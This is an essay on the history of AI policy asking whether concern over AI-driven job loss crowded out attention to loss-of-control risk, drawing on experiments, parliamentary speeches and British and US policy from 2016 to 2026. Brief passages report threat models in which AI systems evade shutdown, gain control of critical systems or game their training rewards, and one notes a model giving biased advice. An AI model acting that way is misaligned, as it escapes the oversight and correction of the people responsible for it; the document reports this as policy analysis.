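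Attention to one AI risk could also reduce attention to another by shaping how people understand AI. Jones and Baumgartner argue that people tend to see a complicated issue from one side at a time. In the 1950s Americans thought of nuclear power as progress, but by the 1960s they associated it with accidents, pollution and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists may know about the neglected side for years without anybody in power taking it up. Perhaps officials similarly learned to see AI as an economic question. If so, holding more meetings on AI would not have broadened their view, because the meetings would have been about skills and growth.

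Attention to an issue can also generate more attention. Wolfe and colleagues describe how rising crime in the mid-1980s led to more news coverage and public concern, then more lawmaking, then still more coverage, and this cycle continued after crime had stopped rising. If attention to AI worked the same way, each report on jobs would have made it easier to commission the next report on AI, including one on losing control of it.

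### What headlines about extinction did to readers

The best experiments on AI come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, a familiar complaint that is often made about policymakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords has said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate risks.

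Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only their topics would differ.

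All participants then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Scale | Study | Difference | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
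| | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How large the impact of immediate harm would be | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| How likely immediate harm is within ten years | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted the *p*-values upwards because, with so many tests, three or four would probably pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck. The only result in the table that looks like distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed the threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm as well.

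This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people care less about the harms they already know. Job losses stayed among the risks that most concerned participants. But participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a government has to divide a limited staff among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but points out that it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

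Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether fear of extinction reduces concern about harms like job loss. For the years before 2023, the delay argument needs the reverse to be true, that concern about job loss reduces fear of losing control. A result in one direction need not hold in the other. Participants thought existential harm much less likely than immediate harm, and a weakly held worry may be easier to reduce.

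### An experiment in the right direction

Hoes and Gilardi's studies can partly answer this question, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential ones. They plot those ratings in their article but don't estimate the effect, which could be calculated from their public data. This would be an imperfect test for job loss, since the immediate risks in their studies also included bias and misinformation.

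A better experiment would use officials and require them to make trade-offs. Researchers could give one group of civil servants a briefing on AI and job loss, a second group a briefing of the same length on farm subsidies, and a third group no briefing. Each official would then divide 20 new staff posts among loss of control, retraining and several subjects unrelated to AI. If the officials who read about job loss gave fewer posts to loss of control than the other groups did, the briefing would have crowded out attention to that risk. There would be no such crowding out if they instead took the extra posts for retraining from unrelated subjects such as farming or transport.

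The farming group is needed because any briefing might tire people or make its own subject seem urgent. The main obstacle is finding enough officials. Researchers would need about 250 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and nearly 1,600 for a tenth of a standard deviation. Even then, they would learn only what officials do in the hour after a briefing, while the delay argument is about officials' habits over several years.

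### Swedish opinion pages

Newspapers have limited space, so they are a reasonable place to look for one AI risk crowding out another. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023. They found 318, of which 74 were actually about AI. Three academics then sorted these 74 by the kind of risk central to the argument. Thirty-two had no such risk, 31 were about short-term risks, meaning concrete problems such as biased face recognition, and 11 were about long-term risks, which were hypothetical or threatened humanity's existence.

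After ChatGPT appeared, pieces on short-term risk increased most, but those on long-term risk also became more common, so the growth of one did not push out the other. They may even have encouraged each other. On 18 February 2023 *Göteborgs-Posten* printed a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed another, titled roughly "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems". (Moa Johansson co-wrote both the second piece and the study, and left the coding of the piece to a colleague.) The title describes such alarm as a distraction, but if the piece was a reply, the alarm gave its writers an occasion to write about present problems.

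Eleven articles are too few to support a strong conclusion, especially as one mathematician contributed to four of them. ChatGPT also gave people a reason to write about every side of AI at once, so attention to short-term and long-term risks could have risen together even if they were competing. Attention to long-term risk might have grown more if attention to short-term risk had grown less. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the investment first and the worry afterwards.

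Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 pieces. None of the 14 was about long-term risk, and most were not about risk at all. This fits politicians preferring to write about AI as an opportunity better than it fits worry about short-term risk displacing worry about long-term risk.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg offer evidence from closer to government. They collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. A search for AI terms in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches, and a language model identified 5,317 of these as connecting AI with work. The model agreed with a human coder on about 98 percent of a sample of 538 speeches.

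Speeches found by the AI search rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of them that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. The rest also grew, from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of all speeches.

| In every 10,000 speeches | 2023 | January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On AI | 106 | 170 |
| On AI and work | 19 | 57 |
| On AI but not work | 87 | 113 |

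Parliamentary speeches on AI and work tripled, while speeches on other AI topics grew by about 30 percent. If the total number of speeches on AI had stayed at 106, the 57 on work would have left only 49 on other AI topics. The total grew instead, so the extra speeches on work must have taken time from subjects other than AI. Even in 2026, speeches on AI and work were well below 1 percent of all parliamentary speeches, too small a share to explain much neglect of any other subject.

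They were often not about fear, either. Chueri and Törnberg sorted the responses that speakers proposed:

- 55.2 percent were for enabling and investing in AI.
- 21.8 percent were for regulating or restricting it, and more than a third of these concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative workers.
- 20.6 percent were for training.
- 2.3 percent were for compensation, such as unemployment insurance, shorter hours or a basic income.

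About nine in ten radical-left speeches that expressed a clear view of AI's effect on work presented it as a threat. Radical-right parties, whose voters include many of the workers most exposed to automation, sounded much like conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats. In these four groups, 80 to 86 percent of such speeches mentioned opportunity and only about a third mentioned a threat, with some mentioning both. Members of governing parties were also more optimistic than the opposition. A politician who talks about AI and jobs today is therefore quite likely to be asking for more AI. If such speeches do make it harder to raise concerns about losing control of AI, it may be because they make delay sound harmful, not because they use up the audience's fear.

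The speeches are fairly strong evidence against a simple trade-off between AI topics since 2023. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, which Chueri and Törnberg did not count separately. The 113 speeches on other aspects of AI could include many about dangerous systems or hardly any. The search was also deliberately broad, so some of them may have mentioned AI only in passing.

The speeches also cannot show what happened before 2023, because the collection begins just after ChatGPT's release. When interest in AI is growing quickly, attention to every AI risk can grow at once. Risks should compete more for attention when AI receives a small, steady amount of it, as may have been the case in 2018. Speeches in full sessions of parliament are also a poor measure of how officials spend their time. A ministry could close its only AI safety team without anyone mentioning it in the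 chamber.

### Which officials had to choose

Governments certainly neglect some problems because they are busy with others, but there is little evidence that attention to job loss made them neglect the risk of losing control of AI. Most of the White House staff who worked on the 2016 jobs report would not otherwise have been studying superintelligence. A government can follow many subjects at once because it divides them among different staff.

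Attention to job loss could most plausibly have crowded out other AI risks where a handful of people covered all of AI. Terah Lyons, who helped to run the White House consultation and then co-wrote the jobs report, could not have spent the same weeks writing a plan for responding to a milestone towards general AI. But nobody seems to have proposed that she write one, and the new administration might have ignored it. Britain's Office for AI was also small enough that one task could take staff time from another, but the work that ministers listed ahead of long-term safety in 2021 had little to do with job loss. Staffing records or rejected proposals from such small offices could still show that work on job loss displaced work on other risks.

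The record better supports the subtler claim that officials came to see AI from only one side, but that side was probably growth and competitiveness rather than job loss. Speeches since 2023 emphasize growth and competitiveness much as the earlier national strategies did.

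## What the turn to catastrophic risk in 2023 was built on

Appointments, budgets and official papers are a better record than speeches of what governments did in 2023, when several began to act on catastrophic AI risk. If their earlier work on automation had prepared them for this, some trace of it should appear in that record.

Resemblances are easy to find afterwards, so it helps to fix a test first. The earlier work contributed something if at least one of these links exists:

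- The same office dealt with both risks.
- The same people worked on both.
- Money meant for one paid for the other.
- Officials dealing with catastrophic risk cited a document on automation.

A similar idea is not enough to show that the 2023 work built on earlier policy, since two groups of officials can think of it separately. A link to AI policy in general is weaker evidence that concern about job loss mattered than a link to policy on automation. Britain's Office for AI coordinated policy on many subjects, so if the 2023 work drew on it, that would show that having some kind of AI policy helped, whatever ministers thought about jobs.

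### What Britain already had

The AI Council, a group of outside experts who had advised British ministers since 2019, responded quickly to ChatGPT. In December 2022 it sent ministers a memo urging them to build up national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such chatbots. Ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models the following March. The AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), a briefing note from April, offered the taskforce the members' preparatory work and listed seven functions that Britain needed. The first was a "proving ground" for testing what the models did well and where they failed.

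This is close to what the AI Safety Institute began doing seven months later, and is the best sign that older advisers helped shape the new policy. But it drew little on the debate about automation. The council mentioned job losses once, in a list of harms that also included bias and monopoly, and recommended retraining in a passage on education. None of its seven functions concerned displaced workers.

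It is easier to trace the origins of the white paper on AI regulation, which the government published in March 2023. In the 2021 national strategy, ministers had promised a white paper on whether Britain needed more rules that applied across sectors. The AI Council also commented on the white paper, and minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that Viscount Camrose, the new minister for AI, thanked members for their input that April.

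Yet ministers used the white paper to argue for light regulation. Ritchie and colleagues report that they thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models and feared that doing so would stifle innovation. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee of 2018, dismissed the result as "toothless exhortation". Events soon overtook this approach, which was the best-documented product of earlier British AI policy. Camrose later conceded to a UK parliamentary committee that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety after the white paper. He said the paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation too much, but insisted that its content had not.

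One idea in the white paper did carry over into the newer policy. In September 2023, the government announced in a ministerial statement (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023) that it had set up a central function to identify, measure and monitor AI risks, using expertise from the taskforce among others. The AI Council had discussed the white paper's proposals for central functions in April. The new function was to cover AI risks of every kind, however.

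### The taskforce and its new people

In late March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Ian Hogarth, a British technology entrepreneur, signed it, as Ritchie and colleagues note. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to discuss the danger, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. The companies are a more likely source of the idea than the Lords committee, because they proposed a summit only weeks before the announcement and the committee had done so five years earlier.

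Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken at the White House's safety workshop in Pittsburgh in 2016. He is a link between that year and the policy of 2023, but through the discussion of safety, which had its own workshop.

On 18 June the government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), he agreed to measures such as selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. He reported to the prime minister, and the taskforce was modelled on the one that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

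Ministers announced the taskforce's initial £100 million to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and encourage their wide adoption, not out of worry about jobs. Sunak then turned the taskforce towards safety. By the test above, the budget links catastrophic risk to the fear of falling behind other countries.

The sum covered two financial years, according to the senior official Emran Mian's evidence for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). That is about £50 million a year, or a little over $60 million. In 2016 the Future of Life Institute had asked the much richer American government to spend about the same amount on AI safety.

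In a progress report that the UK government published in September, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, the department housing the taskforce had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had interrupted his PhD to join in April. By that count, the department apparently had no such researcher when it published the white paper.

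In the 2021 strategy, ministers had promised to assess whether the government had enough technical expertise to deal with general AI. If officials made that assessment, it did not lead to much hiring. (Hogarth had some reason to stress how little he started with, since it made his own recruitment look better, but a count of one leaves little room for exaggeration.)

He recruited from universities, companies and the centre of government. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, and David Krueger, who worked on AI alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the research. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. None of them seems to have come from work on automation.

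Sunak also chose two representatives to prepare the summit: Matt Clifford, a start-up investor, and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford. Clifford told MPs that both "were hauled in from outside", but he praised the "extraordinary talent base" he had found among the department's AI policy staff when he arrived ten weeks earlier. Those officials are the strongest evidence that earlier AI policy helped. They could draft a declaration and negotiate it with other governments, even if almost none could have tested a model for dangerous behaviour.

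Meanwhile, the government was parting with existing advisers. The AI Council held its last meeting three days after Hogarth's appointment (*AI Council*, 2023). Its listed members included executives, academics and Wendy Hall, the UK AI Skills Champion. On 7 July the government announced that the members' terms were ending and that a wider group of experts would advise the department. In the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), ministers credited the council with a key role in both the 2021 strategy and the white paper.

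The government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that September. Former members told Computer Weekly that existential risks seemed to be the current focus, at least in the prime minister's office. The advisers' fixed terms may simply have expired, so the changes don't necessarily reflect a judgment of their work. But ministers who felt that their advisers had prepared them for catastrophic risk would have had good reason to keep them on during those months.

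### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Clifford told MPs that the agreement was not law and that the companies could, in theory, abandon it the next day.

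Sunak then made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The institute took over the safety research and testing, while the department kept the taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The institute therefore grew out of a body with an economic purpose and dropped that purpose within months.

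Besides the vaccine taskforce, Clifford mentioned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent, and it inspired a plan for a regular report on the state of AI science under Bengio. The ministerial foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) compares the release of ChatGPT to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. A UK government paper on frontier AI found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though it noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. It said such a threat would require AI systems to outpace countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Nick Bostrom had described the problem of AI systems avoiding being switched off to the White House in 2016.

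Ministers who had heard for years that AI would transform work may have found it easier to believe that it could have another large effect, and visible links such as budgets would not show this. But the offices, money and documents behind Britain's turn to catastrophic risk in 2023 came from elsewhere, so the argument that the jobs debate prepared the country for it depends mainly on this kind of hidden influence.

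### Michael Osborne's two appearances

The best candidate for a link through people is Michael Osborne, who produced the Oxford estimate with Carl Frey. Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in June 2016 and again in January 2023. It is tempting to tell this as the story of an expert who went from worrying about jobs to worrying about extinction. (Both transcripts name the witness as Michael. Exeter College, Oxford's *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks* uses Maike and "her".)

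The first hearing for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) was largely about work. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte, who had collaborated with Frey and Osborne, said that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and helped to create 3.5 million better-paid ones. Osborne explained that a machine can eliminate a job without doing all of it, as word-processing software did away with the typing pool without making coffee or chatting with colleagues. He agreed that general AI was "a very distant prospect".

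But the MPs also asked about control. Tania Mathias wanted to know how anyone could verify that a system that learns was still working as intended, and apologetically called this "the Hollywood question". "I do not think it is a Hollywood question," Osborne replied. Osborne considered it critical for the field, and was a critic of deep learning, now the basis of nearly all advanced AI, because it made such checks harder. Mathias then asked whether people could build AI aligned with human values, but the discussion soon ended in a joke about Tibetan AI.

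The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded that it had also received written evidence from Bostrom's institute and three similar groups for a session that May. Like the White House in the same year, it had heard about both job loss and catastrophic risk.

The second hearing took place on 25 January 2023, two months before the first open letter. Osborne appeared with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, who said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". Cohen compared the usual way of training AI to training a dog with treats, which works until the dog finds the cupboard where they are kept. He said that a bear trained the same way would probably just take the whole bag.

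According to the transcript for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said, called the bleak scenario realistic, and thought that advanced AI might pose as much risk of extinction to people as people had posed to the dodo. Osborne also spoke about biased hiring software, paperwork in the health service and "churn in labour markets", and recalled with some satisfaction that people had laughed in 2013 at the forecast that fashion models were 98 percent likely to be automatable.

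Osborne thought human-level AI was possible this century but still not imminent, a view of the timing that had changed less than the story suggests. Osborne described an arms race as the new development. Under pressure from OpenAI, Google had said publicly that it would reconsider how much risk to accept when releasing AI tools.

Osborne connects the two debates, because he worked on job loss and later warned Parliament about catastrophe, but the connection is weak. His expertise in machine learning explains both the 2013 estimate and the later warning. The estimate probably made him better known in Westminster, in which case the jobs debate helped him get a hearing. The committee itself can have had little memory of 2016, because only two of the MPs present in 2023, Carol Monaghan and Graham Stringer, had been there then.

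The committee continued to hear about job loss after Osborne's warning. In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary", Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the committee that AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution had. He also said that some people might need retraining, the Jersey Evening Post reported.

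### The Senate hearing and the executive order

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. According to the official transcript, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman as having written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was. The usual account is that Blumenthal mistook a warning about the end of humanity for one about unemployment, but his "may" makes that a little less certain.

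Blumenthal was guessing that Altman's worst fear was job loss, and he gave Altman the chance to correct him. Altman did not. He answered that GPT-4 was a tool, that it would eliminate some jobs and create better ones, and that he was optimistic. Christina Montgomery of IBM described her company's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. The third witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, objected. He did not think Altman's worst fear was job loss, and he pointed out that Altman had never told the senators what it was.

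When asked to respond, Altman said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction risk.

The exchange is good evidence that job loss was still the large AI danger that a senior politician thought of most readily. But an AI company's chief executive was also content to answer about jobs. At a hearing soon afterwards, Blumenthal cited warnings about biological threats and interference with nuclear weapons as well as job loss, and said "the future is not science fiction or fantasy", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

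At the May hearing, Senator Dick Durbin asked which existing agency could respond to the challenge of AI. Marcus named the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, then recommended a new cabinet-level organisation. He did not mention the subcommittee that the White House had told in 2016 to watch for milestones towards general AI. If that subcommittee kept an up-to-date list of milestones, it had no visible influence on policy in 2023. The witnesses cited the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models, and the senators repeatedly brought up their failure to regulate social media.

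President Biden's executive order followed on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government about training runs and safety tests for systems more advanced than any that then existed. The council had recommended in 2016 that industry keep the government informed of its progress. The order made something similar compulsory, but a resemblance does not count under the test.

Two offices did appear in both periods. The order required the Council of Economic Advisers to write another report on AI and the labour market, but this was again work on jobs. The government also placed its new AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had been testing machines for decades before the Oxford estimate. In May, Blumenthal had cited NIST's face recognition tests as an example of the scorecards he wanted for AI models.

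### The complaint that workers were left out

In 2023 the complaint that catastrophic risk was a distraction came from people who cared about work. Days before the Bletchley summit, the Trades Union Congress and more than a hundred other organisations published an open letter to Sunak, objecting that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and that large technology companies dominated it. One of their examples was a worker dismissed by an algorithm. This complaint is about how employers use AI to manage people, and it would be just as serious if AI never replaced any workers.

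The following week, an MP suggested that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that the press had "massively oversold" the split between present and future risks, and pointed to the published list of civil society groups that had attended. Clifford added that the institute had shown delegates a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. But he also said that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that countries still disagreed about whether unequal economic effects were a safety issue.

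The unions therefore had fair grounds to criticize the agenda, but there is less evidence that concern about catastrophe took anything away from workers. Biden's order, published the same week, included measures on both catastrophic risk and workers, and the money Sunak redirected to safety was never meant for people who lost their jobs.

### The two risks in late 2026

By the end of 2026 both risks were prominent and had become more concrete. In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). Employers had mostly failed to hire people rather than laid them off, and the researchers named AI as a possible cause. Retraining schemes and unemployment insurance are designed for people who have lost a job, so they are a poor fit for someone who never got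 a first one. The same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier laboratories and let the government block risky training. He also wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Ten years earlier, at Pittsburgh, he had thought it was too early to work directly on the dangers of superintelligence.
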